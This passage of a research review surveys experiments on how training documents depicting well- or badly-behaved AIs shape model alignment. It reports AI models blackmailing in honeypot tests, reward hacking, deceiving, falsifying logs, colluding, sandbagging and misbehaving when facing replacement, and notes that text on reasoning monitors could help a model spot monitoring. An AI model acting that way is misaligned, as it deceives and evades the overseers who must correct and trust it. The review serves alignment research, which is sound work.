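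| Arm | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned text added | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned text added | 13% | 12% | 9% |

The aligned arm kept most of its advantage. Without a system prompt, its rate was a little higher than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, and the synthetic documents, which concerned deception and power-seeking. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size trained without these documents, also had a low rate, scoring 8% with the longest of the three prompts.

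The result for the misaligned arm is much more surprising. This model was trained on millions of documents about misbehaving AIs, yet after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model under every prompt. The same happened on the Textbook questions. If models simply came to act like the AIs in their training text, this one should have been the worst of the four.

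Tice and colleagues suggest that exposing a model to undesirable behaviour early in training may lead it to represent that behaviour more clearly, which would make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. Earlier work on toxic text is consistent with this. The idea is plausible, but the safety examples in post-training had little to do with the misconduct in the synthetic documents, so it's not obvious how they could have targeted it. The idea also doesn't explain why part of the improvement came before post-training. The misaligned arm's rate fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its data had not changed. Tice and colleagues did not expect this and found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would explain it.

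Timing also appears to matter, because models given the misaligned text only late in training did worse than the unfiltered model, at 42% and 43% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt.

With the post-trained rates under that prompt, the earlier calculation gives a shared effect of about −18 points and a conduct effect of about 6. With the "You are an AI assistant" prompt, it gives about −21 and 7. If the assumption behind the calculation is right, the shared effect remained after post-training, while the conduct effect fell by about two-thirds. Whether or not the assumption holds, the gap between the two synthetic arms shrank from 42 points to 12.

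The system prompts provide a little more evidence, from comparisons within a single model, but it is mixed. Telling the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its misalignment rate from 35% to 41% on the Articles questions and from 29% to 39% on the Textbook questions. The filtered model's rate rose by at most about 1 point. This is what one would expect if ordinary web text leads models to associate AIs with bad behaviour, and differences between training runs can't explain a change within one model. But the same prompt made no difference to the misaligned arm, which was trained on the most text about misbehaving AIs, and it lowered the rate for Llama 2 7B, an older open model, from 44% to 30%.

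### Filtering when aligned text is present

Filtering lowered misalignment less when aligned documents were also added to the training data. Tice and colleagues trained another model on filtered data plus the aligned documents, and its base-model misalignment rates were 4.2% on the Articles questions and 4.0% on the Textbook questions. The model trained on unfiltered data plus the aligned documents had rates of 9.2% and 5.9%. Filtering therefore lowered the rates by 5 and 2 percentage points, compared with 14 and 18 points when no aligned documents were added.

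After post-training, the remaining difference was small and inconsistent. The filtered version did slightly better than the unfiltered version with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt (7% against 9%), but slightly worse without a system prompt (16% against 13%). Tice and colleagues conclude that the gain does not justify the work of filtering at scale and the risk of losing useful data.

That seems right for most purposes, although the gain looks different as a proportion, because a rate of 9% can't fall by 14 points. On the Articles questions, filtering removed about a third of the misaligned choices without aligned text and more than half with it. On the Textbook questions, it removed 45% without aligned text and about a third with it. For a developer worried about rare but disastrous misconduct, halving a low rate could matter a lot, if the result held up in further runs. Any benefit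 could still be attributed only to removing the blocklist's broad category of text, since this comparison doesn't isolate natural text about misaligned AIs either.

Tice and colleagues still see a use for selective filtering. For instance, detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when it is being monitored. A developer would remove that text because of the knowledge it contains, regardless of how the AIs in it behave.

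### Effects on other dispositions

The main test covers a fairly narrow set of choices, mostly about deception, oversight, power and self-preservation. To see whether the effects went further, Tice and colleagues gave the models about 8,000 multiple-choice personality questions from the TRAIT benchmark. The questions cover the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In one question, a user asks whether it's acceptable to destroy a rival's business as revenge. Two of the four answers encourage it, and the other two suggest something more reasonable.

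The base models barely differed on the Big Five. On the Dark Triad, according to the paper's text, the aligned documents led to lower Machiavellianism and psychopathy than either the unfiltered data or the misaligned documents. In the chart's caption, however, the model with the lowest scores is labelled "filtered + synthetic misalignment". No such model appears in the paper's results tables, so the caption is probably a mistake and may be meant to describe the filtered model with aligned text. If the caption were correct, misaligned text would have improved the model's personality scores. Most of the differences disappeared after post-training.

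The filtered model scored higher on the Dark Triad than the unfiltered one, although it had done better on the main test. Tice and colleagues think that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and so answered closer to chance. If they're right, the higher score reflects missing knowledge more than malice, and the personality scores are hard to compare between arms. A developer could also reach opposite conclusions about the same filter depending on which of the two tests they used.

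Two experiments tested whether the effects last through further training. In the first, the post-trained models were trained on another 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Companies often train models further on harmless tasks like these, which can weaken earlier safety training. The models' misalignment rates generally stayed about the same. If post-training had only hidden the tendencies from pretraining, those tendencies might have returned. The aligned arm's advantage therefore seems fairly durable, at least under this kind of training.

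The second experiment, on emergent misalignment, had a less encouraging result. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues trained each of the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They then asked open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. All four models became misaligned on all three datasets, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on the financial advice, the aligned model recommended "absolute censorship" to prevent conflict. Aligned text changed which action the model chose by default, but it gave no clear protection against later training on harmful advice.

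### One training run for each arm

Tice and colleagues trained each arm only once. Their error bars, mostly 1 or 2 points, come from variation between the eight versions of the prompt, so they indicate how much the wording matters but not how much the result would change with another training seed. Tice and colleagues say that they could not afford repeated runs and that other research has found training to be surprisingly stable across seeds. They also tested the models at several points during midtraining.

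These answers are reasonable, but the capability tests in the same paper are a reason for some caution. On PIQA, a test of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, the post-trained unfiltered model scored 66%, while the models that received aligned or misaligned text throughout training scored 55% and 54%. Tice and colleagues suggest that differences in the order of the training data are one possible cause of such changes. If document order can change a score by anywhere near that much, the 6-point rise in the misaligned arm could easily be due to chance, and even the 13-point reversal after post-training needs to be replicated.

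The evidence that aligned text lowers the base models' scores is much stronger. Tice and colleagues trained six base models with aligned text, adding it at different stages and to filtered or unfiltered data, and all six scored below 10% on both splits. Some of these models share an earlier pretraining run, so they are not six independent experiments, but chance is still very unlikely to explain a drop of more than 30 points every time.

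### Documents and questions from the same source

The synthetic documents also came from the test questions. The writing models were given the question, the two options and the chosen action, and were told not to repeat the options word for word. This makes the test partly circular, as described earlier. Tice and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They report that stories about virtuous AIs worked far less well, and say the main reason may be that the synthetic documents resemble the questions.

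The Textbook split guards against the simplest version of this problem because none of its questions had documents of their own. The effect of aligned text was nearly as large on this split. The small effect of misaligned text disappeared, so it may have depended on close overlap with the test. But the Textbook questions are still fairly similar to the Articles questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same format and on many of the same themes. In the printed examples from both splits, the aligned option usually has the AI report something to its overseers or accept their decision. A model that has learned "AIs report things to humans" could do well on either split.

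A developer would want a model to learn that lesson, among others, but it is uncertain whether the model would apply it in a long programming task, where nobody lists the options and reporting a mistake means more work. Tice and colleagues used single questions because their models were too small for realistic tasks with tools, and they chose to compare more kinds of training data instead of training fewer, larger models. They say that the scores reflect tendencies and not the ability to carry out a misaligned plan.

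They checked that the questions measure something recognisable as misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The few exceptions include questions with a debatable answer key. In one, the "aligned" AI passes on safety information through a channel it has no authority to use. These results show that a capable model can recognise which option the question writer had in mind, much as agreement between annotators shows that they can apply a label.

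The emergent misalignment experiment provides better evidence. Models scored much higher on the main test after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, even though that advice was unrelated to the test questions. The test therefore responds to at least one kind of misalignment that was not built into it. But these changes were large, so they don't show that the test can detect the smaller differences that a finer set of labels might produce.

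## Training comparisons of fiction, reasons and framing

The ship story and the hospital report from the earlier example differ in genre and in whether the text gives the AI's reasons. Several groups have run training comparisons relevant to differences like these. But few of the comparisons change one attribute at a time, and many use chat transcripts instead of documents, so working out what each one implies about a label takes some care.

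### Fiction and exposition

Tice and colleagues tried two kinds of story as alternatives to the scenario-based documents in their main experiment. One mix consisted of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. The other consisted of new stories, set in many places and periods, about a virtuous entity identified by a special token instead of being called an AI. This entity behaved according to a list of principles for good AI character. In both mixes, the virtuous character was often not the main character. The researchers added each mix to the midtraining data of a model whose other training data had been filtered with the blocklist.

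Both story mixes did much worse than the scenario-based documents. When added at the same stage, those documents lowered a filtered base model's misalignment rate to 2.3% on the Articles questions and 0.8% on the Textbook questions. The model trained on the special-token stories did better than the unfiltered model when the prompt told it that it was the entity from the stories. But filtering alone had already lowered the rate, so this comparison doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

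Kutasov and colleagues had much more success with stories. They gave a base model Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and prompted it to write stories about a superintelligent AI that embodies the constitution. They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by generic chat transcripts. In honeypot tests, which give a model a tempting opportunity to act unethically, this model misbehaved significantly less often than one that received only the chat transcripts. The stories were not about blackmail or the other misdeeds in the tests.

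A later experiment added about 12,000 stories to a larger collection of documents about the constitution. Blackmail and other misconduct in honeypot tests fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories simply showed an AI having a difficult conversation with a user.

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because Tice and colleagues compared stories with documents tailored to the test, while Kutasov and colleagues compared training with and without stories. A story could lower the misalignment rate, but by less than a document that describes nearly the same dilemma as the test question.

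The amount of text is an unlikely explanation. The rewritten fiction came to 881 million tokens, about 63 times as much as the 14 million that worked for Anthropic. How much of that text concerned the AI is another matter. Dividing the reported token counts by the number of texts gives a rough idea:

| Training text | Number of texts | Total tokens | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario-based documents, aligned and misaligned | 14.9 million | about 11 billion | about 740 |
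| Anthropic's added stories | about 12,000 | about 30 million | about 2,500 |
| Special-token stories | 28,872 | 346 million | about 12,000 |
| Rewritten public-domain fiction | 5,219 | 881 million | about 169,000 |

A text of 169,000 tokens is a full-length novel, and a companion who appears in some of its scenes probably makes up little of the text. Tice and colleagues make the same point about plot and scenery in both of their story mixes. By contrast, a short scene in which an AI talks to a difficult user is almost entirely about the AI.

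Model size may also matter. Tice and colleagues suggest that their models were too small to apply the example of a loyal companion on a river trip to a choice about deceiving an evaluator. Anthropic used the much more capable base models behind Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It also trained on its stories in a separate stage, whereas Tice and colleagues mixed theirs into tens of billions of tokens of other text. The stories differed in quality too. Anthropic's later ones narrated how the AI reached its decisions, while those that added a companion to an existing novel may have had little room to do so.

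All of these explanations seem plausible, and the experiments can't separate them. They also can't show whether fiction itself makes a difference, because they didn't compare it with non-fiction. The scenario-based documents that did so well included science fiction passages and film plots. Kutasov and colleagues had no arm with stories about AIs in neutral situations, so some of their improvement could be a topic effect. A cleaner test would use two versions of each scenario, a short scene and a matched factual report. Running that test on a small model and a large one would also show whether model size explains the disagreement.

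### Actions and the reasons for them

Kutasov and colleagues used stories partly because a narrator can explain an action as well as describe it. Their best evidence that reasons matter comes from chat transcripts. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling their honeypot tests and had Claude respond. A language model acting as judge then kept only the transcripts in which the assistant did not give in to the temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these lowered its average misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. The improvement is small given that every transcript showed an assistant refusing a temptation very similar to those in the tests.

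They then added an instruction to the system prompt while generating the responses and removed it before training. The most effective instruction described an AI that thinks carefully about its role in the world, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. Responses generated with it contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%. The pattern was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the improvement did not come from having more examples.

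The transcripts in the weaker set also contain reasons, so the first 7 points of improvement can't be attributed to showing the right action alone, nor the further 12 to adding reasons. In one weaker-set transcript that Anthropic printed, an AI that inspects ships declines to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. In a printed example from the stronger set, the AI discusses its obligations at more length and also plans to record the situation openly and raise its concerns through proper channels. The instruction therefore changed the quality of the reasoning and possibly some of the conduct. A yes/no label for "reasons narrated" would probably be the same for both transcripts.

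Training on the "difficult advice" data, in which the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant, led to a similar result. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more freely without human approval. The assistant discusses the trade-offs but declines to pick a threshold, because the people responsible for the grid should decide. Three million tokens of such advice lowered the honeypot misalignment rate to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

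Kutasov and colleagues produced this data in several steps and measured the effect of leaving one out. In one step, Claude revised the user's message to make it more realistic. Without that revision, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the error bars of the full version. In the last step, Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the assistant's reply to fit the constitution better. Without that rewrite, the rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%.

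This result matters for label design because the unrevised replies had almost none of the benefit, even though most readers would presumably have labelled them "aligned" and "gives reasons". Those replies already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice, the tone or all of these, and the ablation doesn't show which.

Applying any of this to documents is an inference. In a chat transcript, the model learns to produce the assistant's reasoning in its own replies, whereas in a novel or report it learns to predict a narrator's account of somebody else's reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues examined a similar difference by converting documents about the constitution into questions and answers. The model learned the constitution's contents better from the original documents than from the chat versions, although the gap was less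 clear for open-ended questions about values.

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test with documents, training on specification documents and then fine-tuning on example conversations. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added explanations of the values behind each rule, and the third expanded the rules into many subrules. The versions with explanations and with subrules were the same length, and the training data contained the same number of tokens for all three.

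Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules lowered the misalignment rate in tests where an AI agent discovers that it may be replaced. Both also reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases after training on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations therefore reduced policy misuse more than subrules of the same length did. This is fairly good evidence that reasons in documents can affect a model's behaviour, and Li and colleagues repeated the training with four seeds. But the documents discussed rules for a model, and explaining a rule is different from describing a character's thoughts in a story.

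Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how an interpretability team adapted this method to Gemini 3 Flash. Before generating each document, the team specified which trait it should show, how Gemini's actions would show it and why those actions counted as an example. The document might then quote Gemini's explanation or have an observer infer it. The team found it useful to plan this way and to critique and rewrite each draft thoroughly, but mostly did not test these steps separately. Anthropic also found rewriting useful.

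The same team also ran a small experiment on chat examples that opened by validating the user's emotions. Its training data contained many of these, and the team suspected that they might lead the model to endorse the delusions of a simulated therapy client. After the team removed them and retrained the model, it used such openings in 20% of replies instead of 26%, but endorsed delusions about as much as before. The change in style was modest, however, and a larger one might have had more effect on how much the model endorsed delusions.

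### Endorsed, condemned or excused conduct

A text can also present its AI's actions as good, bad or excusable. The ship story might present the falsified fuel readings as a clever escape, as a betrayal, or as excusable because the owners had asked the AI to test the crew. A developer could reasonably hope that a text presenting a misdeed as wrong is harmless, or even useful, for training.

Hu, Wright and colleagues come close to testing this question in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They wrote one set of documents about a fictional world in which Claude always games its measure of success when it can, and another set in which Claude never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking at a similar rate, and neither contains demonstrations of it. The largest model in their main series exploited its tasks in 4.7% of cases before this training, 9.1% after the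 "always" documents and 3.5% after the "never" documents. The corresponding rates for a separate Haiku model were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Results for smaller models were less consistent, and the "always" documents caused no increase in one of them.

Descriptions alone can evidently change behaviour in either direction. But the two sets of documents differed in how they described Claude's behaviour and in related claims, such as whether Anthropic's training environments are secure. They did not compare approval with disapproval of the same behaviour. Both sets also made the largest model reason more often about how to maximise reward, from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% after the "always" documents and 2.2% after the "never" documents. Hu and colleagues think the "never" documents had this effect because some of them present following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward. A model trained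 on them could learn to reason about reward while exploiting it less.

Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, including nearly all of the added deception. Some smaller effects remained, such as changes in how often the model told users what they wanted to hear. In a further experiment that rewarded reward hacking, models trained earlier on the "always" documents developed much more reward-seeking reasoning than the others, although post-training had hidden the difference until then.

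The evidence about excuses comes from work on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They produced it by training models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In their control examples, the user asked for insecure code for an educational purpose, so providing it was an honest answer to a request rather than apparent sabotage. The wider misalignment largely went away, even though the code was still insecure.

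Two papers from October 2025 with the same main title turned this idea into a method. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models with a system prompt instructing them to show an unwanted trait, then tested them without the prompt. In one demonstration, every training reply was in Spanish and capital letters. When trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while the model still learned to write insecure code.

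Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, similarly changed the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the supplied test cases. In four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the intended skills. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training worked better as inoculations.

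Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the training reply less surprising. The training formula from the start of the report shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gives a malicious reply, treated as a single token, a probability of 0.01 after a neutral prompt and 0.9 after an instruction to be malicious. The loss, −log p with natural logarithms, is then about 4.6 after the neutral prompt and 0.1 after the instruction. Training with the neutral prompt can lower the loss a lot by making the model more malicious in general, whereas training with the instruction can lower it by only about 0.1.

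The content of the instruction matters too. A prompt mentioning that the code often has subtle errors worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not, so the effect is unlikely to come simply from having an extra prompt. Even single words made a difference, since prompts that mention malice worked better than those that only mention being evil. A label such as "condemned" or "excused" might therefore cover texts with quite different effects.

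Tan and colleagues also found that a model trained on statements of unusual taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, became misaligned in other situations. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Careful annotators would not label the unusual tastes as misaligned conduct, so a filter based on that label would miss these examples.

An excuse may also hide a tendency instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the educational experiment and found that only 0.6% of answers were misaligned under standard test conditions. When the test prompts included the educational framing from training, the rate rose to 7.3%, and it was above 20% for questions about gender roles and ruling the world. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern when trained on replies from Claude, but when it was trained on its own replies, the rate under the educational framing was only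 0.05%. Tan and colleagues also found that some system prompts bring the misbehaviour back in inoculated models.

If documents work similarly, fiction could act as such a frame. A model might learn from stories that AIs deceive people in stories, and behave well until a prompt reads like the opening of one. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated their blackmail scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story. A developer comparing a model trained on fiction about misaligned AIs with one trained on news about them would then need to test both with prompts that resemble stories and prompts that don't. Otherwise the fiction could look harmless because the test left out the prompts that trigger its effect. This is speculative, since the framing experiments used chat examples with the frame before each reply.

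The available evidence suggests that attaching a warning to a training document is not a reliable way to limit its influence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether models come to believe false facts from synthetic documents. In some versions, the documents opened with a notice that they were synthetic and false, and in others with a longer preamble listing which parts were untrue. The notices reduced belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Warnings in chat-format training data had the same limited effect.

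A claim that some AI deceived its operators is plausible, so by analogy a disclaimer on the ship story might have little effect. But believing a fact is different from acquiring a disposition, and a note that a document is false is different from a narrator's judgement that the AI in it did wrong. A model could believe that AIs often lie and also learn that lying is bad. The same result suggests that a developer could label stories about good AIs as synthetic without losing their benefit. A commenter on the LessWrong post *alignment pretraining could backfire* recommends doing so and doubts that it would make the stories less effective, but did not test this.

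None of these experiments takes one account of AI misconduct and varies only the text's attitude towards it. For the ship story, this would mean three versions with the same events and ending, in which the narrator approves, disapproves or gives no opinion. The crew's decision to wipe the AI's memory would have to stay in all three, because punishment is a separate attribute and could have its own effect. The Google DeepMind team had a related problem with its documents about good behaviour. Many had a character who criticised Gemini, then realised that Gemini had been right. The team thought this gave the model a muddled signal and added a rule against it, but did not measure the rule's effect.

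### Documents that change later training

Each comparison so far has treated a document as pushing a model's behaviour in one direction. Li and colleagues found that documents can also determine what a model learns from later training.

The experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, an open base model, and a set of conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy was first trained on documents explaining that a model has these preferences because it values affordable things. The other was trained on documents attributing the same preferences to an attachment to American culture. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on the cheese conversations.

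The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The cheese conversations fit both explanations, and the documents determined which one each model applied elsewhere. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the corresponding values less strongly.

Li and colleagues applied the same approach to a more serious problem, misconduct by AI agents facing replacement. They wrote a specification that discusses self-preservation, including how fear of termination can distort judgement. Training on documents about this specification and then fine-tuning on short conversations lowered the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither step alone came close to these results.

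This complicates the definition of causal relevance, because two categories of document could have the same effect on a base model and still lead to different behaviour after post-training. Li and colleagues would have seen little reason to distinguish the two explanations if they had tested their two Llama models only on cheese, since both explanations lead to the same choice of cheese. Documents that explain why an AI acts as it does seem especially likely to have such delayed effects, because they give the model a way to interpret later examples. A developer should therefore compare categories after the kind of post-training the model will receive, and on situations that the post-training examples do not cover.

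It also suggests why the reasons in stories might help. A story in which an AI accepts being shut down could be about obedience, indifference or respect for the people responsible. If the narration makes the reason clear, the model may apply that reason to other examples of accepting correction that it sees in post-training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, and that the models continued to improve. But they did not vary the reasons in the documents while holding the rest fixed.

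### Psychological health or a kind and ethical AI

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic designed many of their added stories to depict good "mental health", reasoning that a model's knowledge of characters draws heavily on human psychology. In these stories, the AI sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narration describes its inner experience. The researchers believe that this content matters but acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well.

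The missing arm would use a rewritten version of the same 12,000 stories. The AI's kind and ethical actions, and its ethical reasons for them, would stay the same, but the narration would leave out the psychological skills. If the original describes how the AI recovers from an insult before helping the user, the new version might describe how it works out what the user needs. The replacement passages should be as long as the originals and focus as much on the AI's thinking.

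Readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment should then rate how kind and ethical the AI seems in both versions. This check matters because removing a psychological skill might also make the AI seem less kind. Patience with an abusive user, for example, is a psychological skill that many readers would also call kindness.

Each set of stories would be added to the same documents about the constitution. A third arm would add stories about AIs doing routine work, and a fourth would add no stories. Suppose the blackmail rate is 24% without stories and 12% with the original ones. If the rewritten stories also give 12% and the routine ones 24%, depicting a kind and ethical AI is enough to produce the improvement. If the rewritten stories give 18%, the psychological content accounts for half of the improvement. If the routine stories also give 12%, the improvement comes from the topic and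 neither quality explains it. Replacing the healthy AI with an anxious but ethical one would instead test whether depictions of poor psychological health do harm.

The comparison should test more than blackmail. The Google DeepMind team used an automated auditor that increases pressure on a model over five turns, because some failures, such as giving in when a user pushes back, cannot appear in a single reply. Stories about composure might help most in that setting. If the two sets of stories led to the same blackmail rate but different behaviour under sustained pressure, the developer would have a good reason to keep psychological health as a separate label.

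## A test in which aligned and misaligned depictions had similar effects

Most experiments on AI depictions can't detect a topic effect, because they train on documents about well-behaved AIs without a matching set about badly behaved ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by Tomek Korbak and colleagues in March 2026, used both. They trained a more capable model on documents that Tice and colleagues had generated, then gave it extensive reasoning training. On most of their chat tests, it made little difference whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly.

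### Three copies of one model

The team began with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action, and another on 230,000 in which it takes the misaligned action. Each set contained about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in. A third copy, the baseline, did not receive this training.

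All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. The tasks covered mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The team left out safety training because it could have strengthened or interfered with the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on difficult science questions and competitive programming, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in behaviour.

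The documents came late in training, the stage at which misaligned text had done lasting harm in the original study. An earlier version of the results, posted on LessWrong by Tice and colleagues, showed the same pattern. Without a system prompt, the misaligned arm's rate after post-training was 60%, compared with 46% for the unfiltered arm.

### Multiple-choice, chat and agentic tests

On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the model trained on aligned documents did best, followed by the baseline and then the model trained on misaligned documents, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often. The gaps shrank further on the Textbook questions, which had no corresponding training documents.

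The five chat tests were more varied. One checked whether replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour. Another took real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception, had the model write the next reply, and used a second model to look for deception in the first model's reasoning. The others covered emergent misalignment, the removal of safety checks that slow a system down, and questions about the model's own goals. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar scores on all five.

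The two exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the model trained on aligned documents behaved better, and the alignment generalization benchmark, where the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better. This benchmark presents difficult trade-offs in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, and grades replies on qualities like concern for long-term outcomes and respect for human agency.

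Both document-trained models matched or beat the baseline on every chat test, and both beat it by a substantial margin on the same two tests.

Averaged over all the agentic tests, in which a model acts over several steps instead of just answering, the three models did not differ significantly. Some of the tests came from a suite that measures covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Others used coding problems that no program could solve honestly, so any model that passed must have cheated. The model trained on the aligned documents scored best on tests of log falsification and collusion between agents, but worst on a test of verifying long documents.

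For most of the chat tests, therefore, a developer would have learned very little from a label for depicted conduct. The category "about AI alignment" might have been more useful, since documents of both kinds did at least as well as no documents. The content of the documents makes this believable. One misaligned document that OpenAI printed is a news feature about an AI monitor that notices a security flaw in another AI's code and keeps quiet about it. The feature presents the episode as a controlled study and discusses its implications for safety design. The aligned example is a film summary in which an AI monitor in a data centre chooses honesty over deception. A model could learn from either document that monitors are supposed to report problems.

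There were signs of the same pattern in the original study, where post-training appeared to shrink the effect of the depicted conduct much more than it shrank the benefit shared by both sets of documents. In OpenAI's chat tests, the effect of conduct seems to have fallen close to zero.

The results still don't justify merging the two categories, because the multiple-choice and blackmail tests both showed a difference. Showing that two effects are equal also requires an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance, and similar scores from one training run per arm are not enough.

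### The missing comparison documents

Another problem is that the baseline model was trained on no text about AI alignment and also on 340 million fewer tokens than the other two models. Either difference could explain its lower scores.

Suppose that effects add up, and that aligned and misaligned conduct have equal and opposite effects. Let B be the baseline's score, e the effect of extra training on any documents of this kind, t the effect of text about AI, g the effect of describing an alignment dilemma, and c the effect of conduct. Then

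score after aligned documents = B + e + t + g + c

score after misaligned documents = B + e + t + g − c.

Half the difference between these scores is c, so the experiment measures the effect of conduct. But their average exceeds the baseline by e + t + g, and the scores of the three models are not enough to separate these terms.

Two more arms would do it. One would train on neutral text about AI, with the same formats, lengths and writing models as the original documents. An AI monitor might choose between two backup schedules, for example, and explain its choice, with nothing ethical at stake. The other would train on matched text that isn't about AI, such as documents about a librarian choosing between two ways to arrange a collection. Suppose the baseline scores 60 on some chat test and both sets of alignment documents lead to a score of 70. These are the simplest possible outcomes:

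| Neutral text about AI | Matched text not about AI | What produced the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | Extra training on any such documents |
| 70 | 60 | Text about AI |
| 60 | 60 | Text about alignment dilemmas |

In the last case, the developer would still not know whether the dilemma has to involve an AI. To find out, it could add an arm whose training text depicts people facing the same dilemmas, such as an auditor who finds a flaw in a colleague's work.

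Even stories about librarians might make a model behave better, because language models that had already been through safety training wrote the original documents, and some of their careful style might carry over to a model that has had no safety training of its own. The extra training stage could also affect how the model responds to later fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues addressed this possibility in their main experiments by training a control model on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. OpenAI's experiment needed a similar control before anyone could attribute the gains to AI as a topic.

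### Rival explanations

Several explanations could account for some or all of the results, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Alignment becomes more salient | Both kinds of alignment document beat neutral text about AI, and their advantage grows during reinforcement learning |
| Too little data | With more documents, aligned and misaligned text have different effects on the chat and agentic tests |
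| Distance from the test | Documents about situations like those in a given test separate the models on that test |
| Later reinforcement learning | The models differ before reinforcement learning and become more alike during it |
| Awareness of being tested | Models trained on either set recognise tests more often, and their advantage shrinks when a test looks like ordinary use |

OpenAI tentatively favours an explanation based on salience, in which the documents make alignment failures easier for the model to recognise, so it acquires good tendencies more quickly in reinforcement learning. This would explain why misaligned text sometimes helped. It is also consistent with the rise in scores during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail. But the training tasks were mathematics, coding and reasoning, and it isn't obvious why these would reward good conduct towards people.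 Salience alone also doesn't explain why the multiple-choice scores followed the conduct depicted in the documents.

The researchers say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same documents were enough to make the models differ on the multiple-choice questions. Kutasov and colleagues used just over 300 million tokens of constitution documents and stories, and reported that this lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25% before reinforcement learning. If OpenAI did use too little text, it was probably too little only for these documents or these tests.

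The distance between the training documents and the test fits the overall pattern best. The effect of conduct was clearest on the questions behind the documents, smaller on the Textbook questions, and absent from most of the chat and agentic tests. The blackmail result fits too, because many of the documents concern self-preservation and deception. However, distance explains only why the two document-trained models would become alike, not why both beat the baseline or why misaligned documents led to the better score on the alignment generalization benchmark.

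Distance may partly be a gap between what a model knows and what it does. When a Google DeepMind team trained Gemini on documents about its good traits, early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the behavioural tests. Similarly, a model might learn from OpenAI's documents which option an AI is likely to choose and pick that option from a list, but not act on it elsewhere.

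The evidence on later reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. OpenAI writes in its introduction that the harm from misaligned documents tended to disappear during reasoning training. But its more detailed account describes a clear difference between all three models on the multiple-choice questions, so the training did not simply erase the differences. During reinforcement learning, the score of the model trained on misaligned documents rose and then fell again, while the other two models' scores stayed flat or fell slightly.

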